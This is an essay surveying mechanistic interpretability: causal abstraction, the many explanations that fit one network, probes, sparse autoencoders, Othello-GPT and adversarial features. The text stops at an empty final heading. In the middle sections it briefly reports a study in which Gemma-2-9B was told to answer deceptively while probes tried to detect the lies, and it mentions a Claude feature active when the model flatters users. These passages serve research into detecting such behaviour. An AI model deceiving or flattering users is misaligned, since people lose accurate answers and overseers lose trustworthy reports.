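In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first works out *x* + *y* and then adds *z*, and that a certain group of neurons, *L*, holds the first sum. The test has three steps:

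1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations of *L*. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activations of *L* with the recorded ones and let the later layers respond.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and answers 12. An answer of 6 would suggest that the later layers do not use *L*, and an answer of 15 would suggest that *L* already holds the total of all three numbers.

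An answer of 12 is good evidence that *L* holds the sum of two numbers, but it doesn't show which two. Each number in the second run is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so swapping the sum of any two adds 6 to the answer. Taking the activations from a run on 4, 6, 9 would separate the possibilities:

| What *L* holds | Answer after swapping from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after swapping from 4, 6, 9 |
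|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| *x* + *z* | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 13 = 15 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the later layers use | 6 | 6 |

A full test covers every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ways to pair them. Suppose the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for every pair, and another group of neurons passes the same test for *z*. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm match corresponding interventions on the network. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and let ω(*i*) be the algorithm's counterpart of an intervention *i* on the network. The condition is:

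τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*)

This resembles the test for coarse-graining a cellular automaton, where simplifying before or after running it had to give the same result. It also requires a kind of conditional irrelevance. The pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6) may produce different activations in *L*, but both activations stand for 9, so swapping them must not change the answer.

Real networks have too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample and report the fraction of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. *PLOT* (2026) and other work in the field call this fraction interchange intervention accuracy.

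This method is stricter than training a second model, called a probe, to read information from activations. A probe might find *z* in the activations of *L* even if the later layers never use it there, while a swap detects only information that affects the answer.

A network can also fail the test. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The sentences were full of words such as "every" and "no". A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and its internal states partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other network was right only 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

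Results are often less clear than in the adding example. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes tests on GPT-2 small, a language model, as it added three numbers from 1 to 10. Three candidate algorithms, each of which adds a different pair first, all matched the model some of the time between layers 5 and 11. The model may begin one step before it finishes the previous one. If so, none of the three algorithms describes it well.

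### How many explanations fit one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass tests like these. The researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

Several procedures compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One computes "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "*A* but not *B*" and "*B* but not *A*", then outputs 1 if either is true. Anyone who had found the network's method should be able to say which procedure it follows.

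Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit, meaning logical steps consistent with its neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

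Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 when the search started from circuits and 8 when it started from algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians rose to 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers had to skip circuits that used most of the network.

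Some of this variety is harmless. A network may contain two circuits that can each perform the task, just as a building may have two staircases that each lead out. A full explanation would mention both circuits rather than pick one as the real one. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in whether they include a connection that does nothing.

The conflicting interpretations are more troubling, but they depend partly on the kinds of explanation researchers allow. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, *A* and *B*, each either 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. The neuron computes "*A* or *B*" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and "*A* and *B*" if we set the threshold at 1.5. Méloux and colleagues allowed only logical steps with two possible values, so they would have to list these as rival interpretations. Someone who could use numbers would avoid the conflict by saying that the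 neuron counts the inputs that are 1.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves a lot of room for different explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, but did not fall significantly after that. So a network that has to do more may allow fewer explanations.

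The problem remained with more realistic data. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then examined its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. In this small part alone, they found 3,209 circuits that worked on the activations real images produced. Choosing the smallest circuit would settle some cases, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

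### When the translation does the work

To swap an intermediate result, a researcher has to know where it is. A network may spread one quantity over several neurons, so researchers often convert the activations into new variables, make the swap, and convert the variables back into activations.

Suppose one layer of the adding network has two neurons, with these activations:

*n*₁ = *x* + *y* + *z*

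*n*₂ = *x* + *y* − *z*

Neither neuron's activation equals *x* + *y*, but half the sum of the two activations does, and half their difference equals *z*. On inputs 1, 2, 3, the activations are 6 and 0, so *x* + *y* is 3 and *z* is 3. On 4, 5, 6, they are 15 and 3, so *x* + *y* is 9 and *z* is 6. A researcher can replace *x* + *y* in the first run with its value from the second, which gives 9 and 3, and convert these back into activations of 12 and 6. If the network's answer is *n*₁, it is now 12, as the algorithm predicts. The same method works for every pair of inputs.

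Another researcher might point out that *n*₁ already holds the total and that the later layers ignore *n*₂. On this account, the network has finished adding by this layer, whereas on the first account the layer holds *x* + *y* and *z* separately and the network has yet to combine them. Both accounts correctly predict the result of every intervention on these two neurons.

The translation in this example is linear, meaning that it only adds and subtracts fixed multiples of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered any reversible translation. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer,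 and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some setting that produces it.

If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, a complicated enough translation can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and set the activations so that the network produces the same output. The match is then perfect because the translation contains the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical test, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names.

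With a flexible translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so they can't have been following an algorithm that solves it. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible translation matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

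Flexible translations also affected conclusions about where in a network a computation happens. In another task, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear translations, the proposed algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With flexible translations, two of the three algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. The remaining algorithm stayed at about 50% whatever the translation, so a translation that exists in theory can still be hard to find.

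These results seriously weaken any claim that rests only on a high score from a very flexible translation, but they do much less damage to claims based on simple translations. In the Pythia models, how well linear translations fitted the algorithm roughly matched how well the model could do the task, so the score rose as the model learned. The flexible translation also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised its examples.

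### Features that depend on the search

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without assuming any particular algorithm, but researchers must still choose between different sets of features. Rebuilding a network's activations accurately doesn't settle which set is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the encoder mixes its outputs in any reversible way, the decoder can undo the mixing and rebuild the activations just as well. Only the preference for sparse features rules out most of these mixtures, and several different sets may be almost equally sparse.

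In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random weights from which training began. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up the model's activations, rather than a complete inventory of the features the model really uses.

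A low overlap doesn't show that the features are wrong. If a forest has 1,000 species of bird and two birdwatchers each list 300 of them at random, about 90 species, or 30% of each list, will appear on both, even though neither birdwatcher has made a mistake. Perhaps a language model has far more than 131,000 features and each autoencoder finds a different selection.

That defence works less well against *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Patrick Leask and colleagues. They compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that larger ones captured some information that smaller ones had missed, but also split features that smaller ones had already found. They then trained another autoencoder on a large autoencoder's directions, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small lists were incomplete, while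 large ones contained combinations of simpler features, a problem birdwatchers don't face because a sparrow isn't a combination of other birds.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues found a different problem. They trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random and used an automated system to score how easy the features were to interpret. The scores were similar to those for trained models.

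A model with random weights still passes information about its input from layer to layer, so a feature that responds to one word may be easy to describe. The result casts more doubt on the score than on the features, because a high score shows that a description fits the inputs that activate a feature, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

If Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly legible, researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by starting from the neurons, which are the same for every team. But they might still disagree about which neurons work together.

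### Limits on the translation

If complicated translations can make any algorithm fit, an obvious remedy is to allow only simple ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the result Sutter and colleagues proved, but give a reason for this restriction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem long before. They argued that, on a loose enough definition, even a rock or a wall carries out almost any computation. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the object's parts to affect one another as the computation describes. The new theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if any translation counts.

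Geiger and colleagues still accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the algorithm fit, since the translation would, in principle, let a researcher control the network by thinking in terms of the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. Researchers have seen only a small part of what a network does, and they usually want to know what it will do with other inputs or after more training.

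Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If we say the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the two results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. The explanation is useful because the same steps can be applied to new items. An algorithm that fits the system only through an elaborate translation gives us no reason to expect success with new items, because the translation may have nothing to do with how the system handles them.

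On this account, correct prediction on new inputs helps decide between explanations. There is also some support for linear translations, because later layers can probably easily use information that a linear translation can extract. In earlier work on a network that compared pairs, Geiger and other researchers found no groups of whole neurons that matched the two-stage algorithm, but rotating one layer's activations, which is a linear translation, revealed a match. Allowing only linear translations is still far stricter than allowing any translation.

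This limit has two difficulties. First, some small networks store information in ways that no linear translation can separate. In one, a vector's direction records which symbol the network has seen, and its size records the symbol's position in a sequence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large language model that stores a causally important quantity this way, but nobody can assume that there are none. Second, as Sutter and colleagues point out, researchers can't test whether features are linear with a method that assumes they are.

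Linear translations can also allow more than one explanation, as the layer with *n*₁ and *n*₂ shows. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logical circuit with much the same structure. One part of it computes the final answer directly, but a translation makes the circuit look as if it works in two stages. They acknowledge that many people would deny that the circuit really uses the two-stage algorithm. Limiting translations therefore rules out the worst cases but does not guarantee a single explanation.

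### Claiming no more than the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues instead recommend accepting that several explanations may fit and claiming only what the evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Suppose researchers want to know why a language model refuses some requests. If certain activations in one layer predict refusal, they can say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the activations affect refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say they have found *the* mechanism, because other parts of the model might have the same effect. A claim about what the model would have done on a particular prompt if the activations had been different requires still more, including a statement of what else stays fixed.

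This last level may be easier to reach with a neural network than with a patient or an economy, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But the rerun wouldn't show that the mechanism was the only one, or that it would work on other prompts.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about the insides of models, drawn from 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count depends on how one interprets ordinary verbs. A researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" a concept, for example, may mean only that a probe can find it there. Even so, the result suggests readers should be cautious about claims to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour.

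Joshi and colleagues also suggest a more precise way to describe what researchers have learned. Explanations that fit the available evidence equally well form an equivalence class, and researchers can claim to know whatever is true in every member of the class. After the swap from 4, 5, 6, three explanations of the adding network remained. In all three, *L* holds the sum of exactly two of the numbers, so we would know this about *L* but not which two numbers it sums. The swap from 4, 6, 9 then reduced the class to one explanation.

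How much researchers can learn therefore depends on what they can vary. If every cheerful text in a data set is about holidays, analysing it won't show whether a feature responds to cheerfulness or to holidays. To find out, researchers need a cheerful text about something else.

This is a good rule for making claims, and it answers part of the objection. When two explanations both fit, researchers still know something, but how much depends on what the explanations have in common. The 159 matches in the XOR network include two algorithms with different intermediate steps, so researchers who knew only what all the matches shared might be able to explain little of how the network works.

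### Matching the steps as well as the answer

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that does well on new data contains the correct explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to find. They call this the "ur-explanation", and it consists of computations on what the network has learned to represent. A researcher's explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

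The rule "add the last two numbers first" gives the same answers as any network that adds correctly, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But it has explanatory faithfulness only if the network adds in that order.

However, Méloux and colleagues already required the intermediate steps to match in their search for algorithms, and they still found 159 matches. An explanation may use the number 9 where the network has a list of activations, so someone has to decide which activations stand for 9. That decision is a translation, which again raises the question of which translations to allow. The closest possible match to a network's activations would be a copy of the network, which nobody could survey.

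Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They build on the well-known argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network that keeps succeeding on new data has probably picked up some real structure in the world. But that doesn't show that it uses the structure in only one describable way. Both procedures for XOR are correct on every input, so we can't tell from a network's success which one it follows.

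They also accept that the *best* explanation for a person depends on what that person already believes and wants to do. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. There could still be a single ur-explanation, just as a road map and a geological map of the same island can both be accurate. But if researchers can only compare their explanations with one another and with experimental results, the existence of a unique ur-explanation doesn't help them choose between two that do equally well.

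### Whether one decomposition has to be right

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether researchers should look for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and don't think that only one of these is real. A neuron's firing is a simple event to someone studying a brain circuit, but to someone studying cells it is a complicated process involving channels that let charged particles through. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best division may then depend on whether they want to control a model's outputs or detect deception.

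This removes much of the worry about autoencoders of different sizes. A small one might have a single feature for dogs where a large one has separate features for poodles and terriers, and both lists could be useful. It also may not matter that "Einstein" splits into simpler features, since an explanation can usefully mention water although water consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

Méloux and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that explanations can coexist if they serve different purposes or describe different levels, but they deliberately kept the purpose and the level the same. Their rival explanations all describe the logical steps by which one network computes one function, so a pluralist can't reconcile them by assigning each to a different level.

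Some rival accounts at the same level may still be equivalent. Physicists can describe a pendulum with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motion. Likewise, the two accounts of the layer with *n*₁ and *n*₂ predict the same result for every intervention on it. We can translate either into the other without losing anything, so someone who has only one isn't missing a fact about what the layer does.

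Pluralism is much less convincing when two explanations conflict about a case that nobody has tested. Suppose one team concludes that a model refuses requests because of a feature for danger, while another concludes that the feature represents weapons. If every dangerous request in their tests involved a weapon, both explanations will fit the results. But only the first predicts that the model will refuse a request for help with a poison, and they can't both be right about that, even if each is useful for a different purpose. The teams would have to test the request to find out which explanation is right about it.

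## Whether the features that drive behaviour mean anything to people

A feature that drives a model's behaviour may not match any human concept, and a network may also carry information that makes sense to people but plays no part in its behaviour. Two teams that disagree about whether a feature represents danger or weapons both assume that it represents something people have a word for. If that assumption is right, anyone can see why the feature makes a model refuse a request.

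### Information that a network carries but does not use

Researchers often look for a concept inside a network by training a probe to read it from the activations. To look for tense, for example, they run the network on thousands of sentences, record one layer's activations for each, and label each sentence as past or present. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations. If it also predicts the labels of new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about tense.

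A probe's success in decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to researchers training the network and the probe separately, for different tasks. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, offer an analogy. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough device might identify from the ripples which word they spelled, but the pond wouldn't represent the word.

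Sometimes a probe succeeds largely by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, so that a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, with 97.3% accuracy, but also got 92.8% of the random labels right. A simpler linear probe did almost as well on parts of speech (97.2%) and much worse on the random labels (71.2%), so its accuracy on parts of speech is better evidence of what the network represents.

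Even a fair probe can find information that the network had no reason to use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task, yet probes identified it with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes were hardly any more accurate on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information probably came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since probes were only 60 to 63% accurate when those vectors were random.

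In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with the features that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B, Google's language model, to answer "True" or "False" deceptively to factual statements, and used a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. With a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how much the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 54 features that ranked highly in both changed 27% of the answers. Removing 54 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

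The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12% of the answers, while removing the probe's own features changed 8.5%. In a separate count, 86 of 90 changes were from "True" to "False", so the shared features may partly represent a tendency to answer "True" rather than the truth of the statement.

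Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the answer changed when the parts of the network's state that correspond to the objects were swapped between images, even though a probe could recover little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

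### When an internal state represents something

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to say what a claim about representation needs besides a successful probe. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

- it carries information about the property;
- the network uses that information to perform its task;
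- it can misrepresent the property, at least in principle.

A probe can test whether a network's activations contain a piece of information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers should remove it so thoroughly that no plausible probe can recover it, leave everything else intact, and see whether the network does worse. Leaving everything else intact is difficult. Suppose a language model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". The same activations may encode both which nouns are singular and the sentence's structure. If erasing one damages the other, a drop in performance won't show which the model used.

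The condition about misrepresentation matters because explanations should cover failures as well as successes. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The mistake makes sense if the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. But if an internal state represented whatever activates it, the state that responded to "waltzes" would represent "verbs and also this noun", so it could never misrepresent anything.

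Harding offers these three conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) includes similar versions of the first two but leaves out misrepresentation. Researchers can often set this disagreement aside, because on either account a state does not count as representing a property if it carries no information about that property or if the network ignores that information.

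### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. So the legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which change with every move.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves in Othello. Its training data were 20 million games, written as lists of moves such as "E3", with no rules or description of the board. Only one in 10,000 of its predictions was illegal. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

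A probe with a hidden layer could read the state of each square from the model's activations, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on a model with random weights. This showed that the information was there. To find out whether the model used it, Li and colleagues did the following:

1. They gave the model an unfinished game and used the probe to read the board from its activations.
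2. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour.
3. They let the later layers run, adjusting these in the same way, and looked at the moves the model now predicted.
4. They compared these with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every illegal move included and every legal move left out.

The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations unchanged. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model can't have copied its answers for those boards from games it had seen.

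This is an unusually good case for saying that a network represents something. The activations carry information about the board, and the model uses it to choose moves. The experiment also shows what misrepresentation would look like, since the edited activations stand for a board that differs from the real game and the model predicts moves that suit the wrong board. (Here the researchers caused the error. It would be even better evidence if the model's own rare illegal moves suited a board it had got wrong.)

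But the model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, while people had looked for black and white. Linear probes had failed to read the colours, which suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed for whose disc it was instead. Linear probes for "black" and "white" were right about 75% of the time, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations also made the model treat a disc as the current player's.

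The earlier probes failed because they relied on weighted sums. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine this value with whose turn it is. That combination is an XOR, which no weighted sum can compute.

The board probably doesn't fully explain the model's predictions either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board could be read. A simpler rule of thumb may be enough when few squares are left. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how Othello models extrapolate from a small amount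 of new data, and found that they tend to rely on the set of legal next moves rather than the board itself.

Othello-GPT was also an easy case because the researchers knew the rules and could work out the correct board for every game. They had a short list of concepts to try, yet only a second team found the right one.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A change too faint for people to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these adversarial examples arise because classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as a kind of malfunction.

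A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. In pictures of dogs, a scattered half of the pixels are on average 0.01 lighter than usual and the others 0.01 darker. In pictures of cats, it is the other way round. If each pixel also varies independently by about 0.2, nobody will notice the difference. But a network can add up the first half and subtract the second. The total, *f*(*x*), averages 100 for dogs and −100 for cats and varies by only about 20, so its sign almost always gives the right answer.

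Now let *y* be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *δ* be a small change to the picture. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging change allowed:

useful: average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

robustly useful: average of the smallest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0

The total in the example is a useful feature, since the first average is 100. But it is not robust, because changing every pixel by 0.02 can shift the total by 200, which brings the second average down to −100.

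To show that real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in another category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

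The new network was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers chose the new labels at random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. In a harder version, they replaced each category with the next one on the list, so they labelled every dog "frog". A network that learned from what people can see would call real dogs frogs and do worse than guessing. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the faint changes.

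This is strong evidence that a feature can be causally relevant even if we learn nothing by looking at it. Whether the feature also lacks meaning is less clear, because "feature" is ambiguous. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the causal work, from its content, what it stands for. The total in the example carries information about dogs, the network uses it, and an altered picture can make it wrong. By Harding's conditions, it could therefore represent "dog", which is an ordinary concept. But people have no concept for the pattern of light and dark that the network uses to detect dogs. Someone told only that the feature means "dog" wouldn't understand why a faint change makes the network classify the picture as a cat.

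The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed the experiment in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). The patterns might be real properties of the world that people can't perceive, in which case scientists could learn from them. Or they might be artefacts of the way a network processes its data. An artefact can still be informative. Lens flare isn't part of the scene in a photograph, but someone who knows how a lens produces it can work out where the sun was. Buckner therefore thinks researchers need a theory of the artefacts networks produce before deciding which patterns to trust and which to discard.

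Later work supports parts of both readings:

- Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that fool a classifier but teach a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples really are just malfunctions.
- Ang Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. Features that people can see remained useful. This makes the invisible patterns look more like shortcuts suited to one kind of training than general facts about cats and dogs.
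- Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance would predict, so the patterns are not completely invisible.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a network will rely on human-interpretable features only if its training favours them. Training for accuracy alone does not favour a dog's ears over the total of 10,000 pixels.

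### How a label can mislead

Some features seem to match a human concept only because researchers have looked at too few examples. The usual way to label a neuron or direction is to collect the inputs that activate it most and ask what they have in common. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this with several collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme within one collection but a different theme within another. A researcher who used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

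They traced the illusion partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that each collection covers. If a neuron responds to a complicated mixture of properties, its strongest examples in a collection of questions may all be about one subject because of what that collection contains. The opposite error can also happen, as with the neuron that seemed to respond to cats and cars, because a single shape may explain examples that look unrelated.

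Researchers now have AI models write most labels, and often grade them as well. Chalmers reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that just under half the features in the largest autoencoder Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable when Claude did the interpreting. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in a version of GPT-2. Even the explanations that had looked most reliable were often wrong about what activates the neuron, and had little or no success predicting the effects of interventions.

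Scores have risen since then, to 95% accuracy for the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. But a poor label can still score well at picking out passages. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among a million passages, the label will fit 950 of the 1,000 that activate the feature, but also 49,950 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the passages that fit the label will then activate the feature.

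A label can also describe the wrong kind of thing. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which supposed "reasoning" features often tracked words that tend to accompany reasoning. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters someone. People can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. So the feature might represent the idea of sycophancy, or it might just be part of what makes the model behave that way. The distinction matters for explaining why the model flatters a user, though it may not matter for detecting that it does.

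### What a list of concepts leaves out

Even a complete list of correct labels might not explain much. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We would also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents. It might represent a war as something that has happened, something that probably will happen, something it is supposing for the sake of argument, or something it aims to bring about.

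Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. People routinely explain each other's behaviour this way, for example by saying that someone took an umbrella because they believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Chalmers argues that explanations of AI systems should also identify propositions and attitudes, and proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal. A log for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

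Current methods supply only pieces of such a log. A probe can sometimes show which concepts belong together. Jiahai Feng and colleagues, for instance, used probes to identify names and countries in a model's activations and then determine which person lived in which country, such as Greg in Italy. Researchers have also edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and recommends flying there to see it. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the edited model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Such patchy effects make it doubtful that the edited state is a belief about where the tower is.

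Some critics object that AI systems can't have beliefs or desires because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a less demanding notion. Even a thermostat has a goal in some sense, such as keeping a room at 70 degrees, and represents the current temperature. This notion avoids the argument about minds, but it also makes beliefs and desires very easy to attribute. We gain very little by saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, because its wiring is just as easy to describe. The same words would be more useful for a system whose goals and beliefs together explained its behaviour in many different situations.

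A related objection is that belief and desire are crude everyday notions that may not suit a machine. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace them with better ones, but expects any useful replacement to include something like goals and a model of the world. Others think such notions are unnecessary because the weights and the input determine everything the system does. Chalmers agrees that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but thinks it may be too hard for people to follow and may miss the system's reasons.

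What happens inside a system may not determine what its states are about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different liquid fills its seas and rivers. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. If the same holds for AI systems, researchers will need to know about a system's surroundings as well as its activations. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings where they are available, and otherwise using a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which is usually enough to explain behaviour.

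The lack of evidence about goals is a more serious problem in practice. To train a probe for a proposition, researchers need examples in which they already know whether it is true. They had these for Othello, but nobody has a list of a language model's true goals. Interventions might help if researchers could first find the states to change, because beliefs and goals should have different effects. Changing the chess program's belief about one queen move should affect whether it makes that move, while changing its goal of winning should affect its play in almost every position.

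### Whether people can learn the network's concepts

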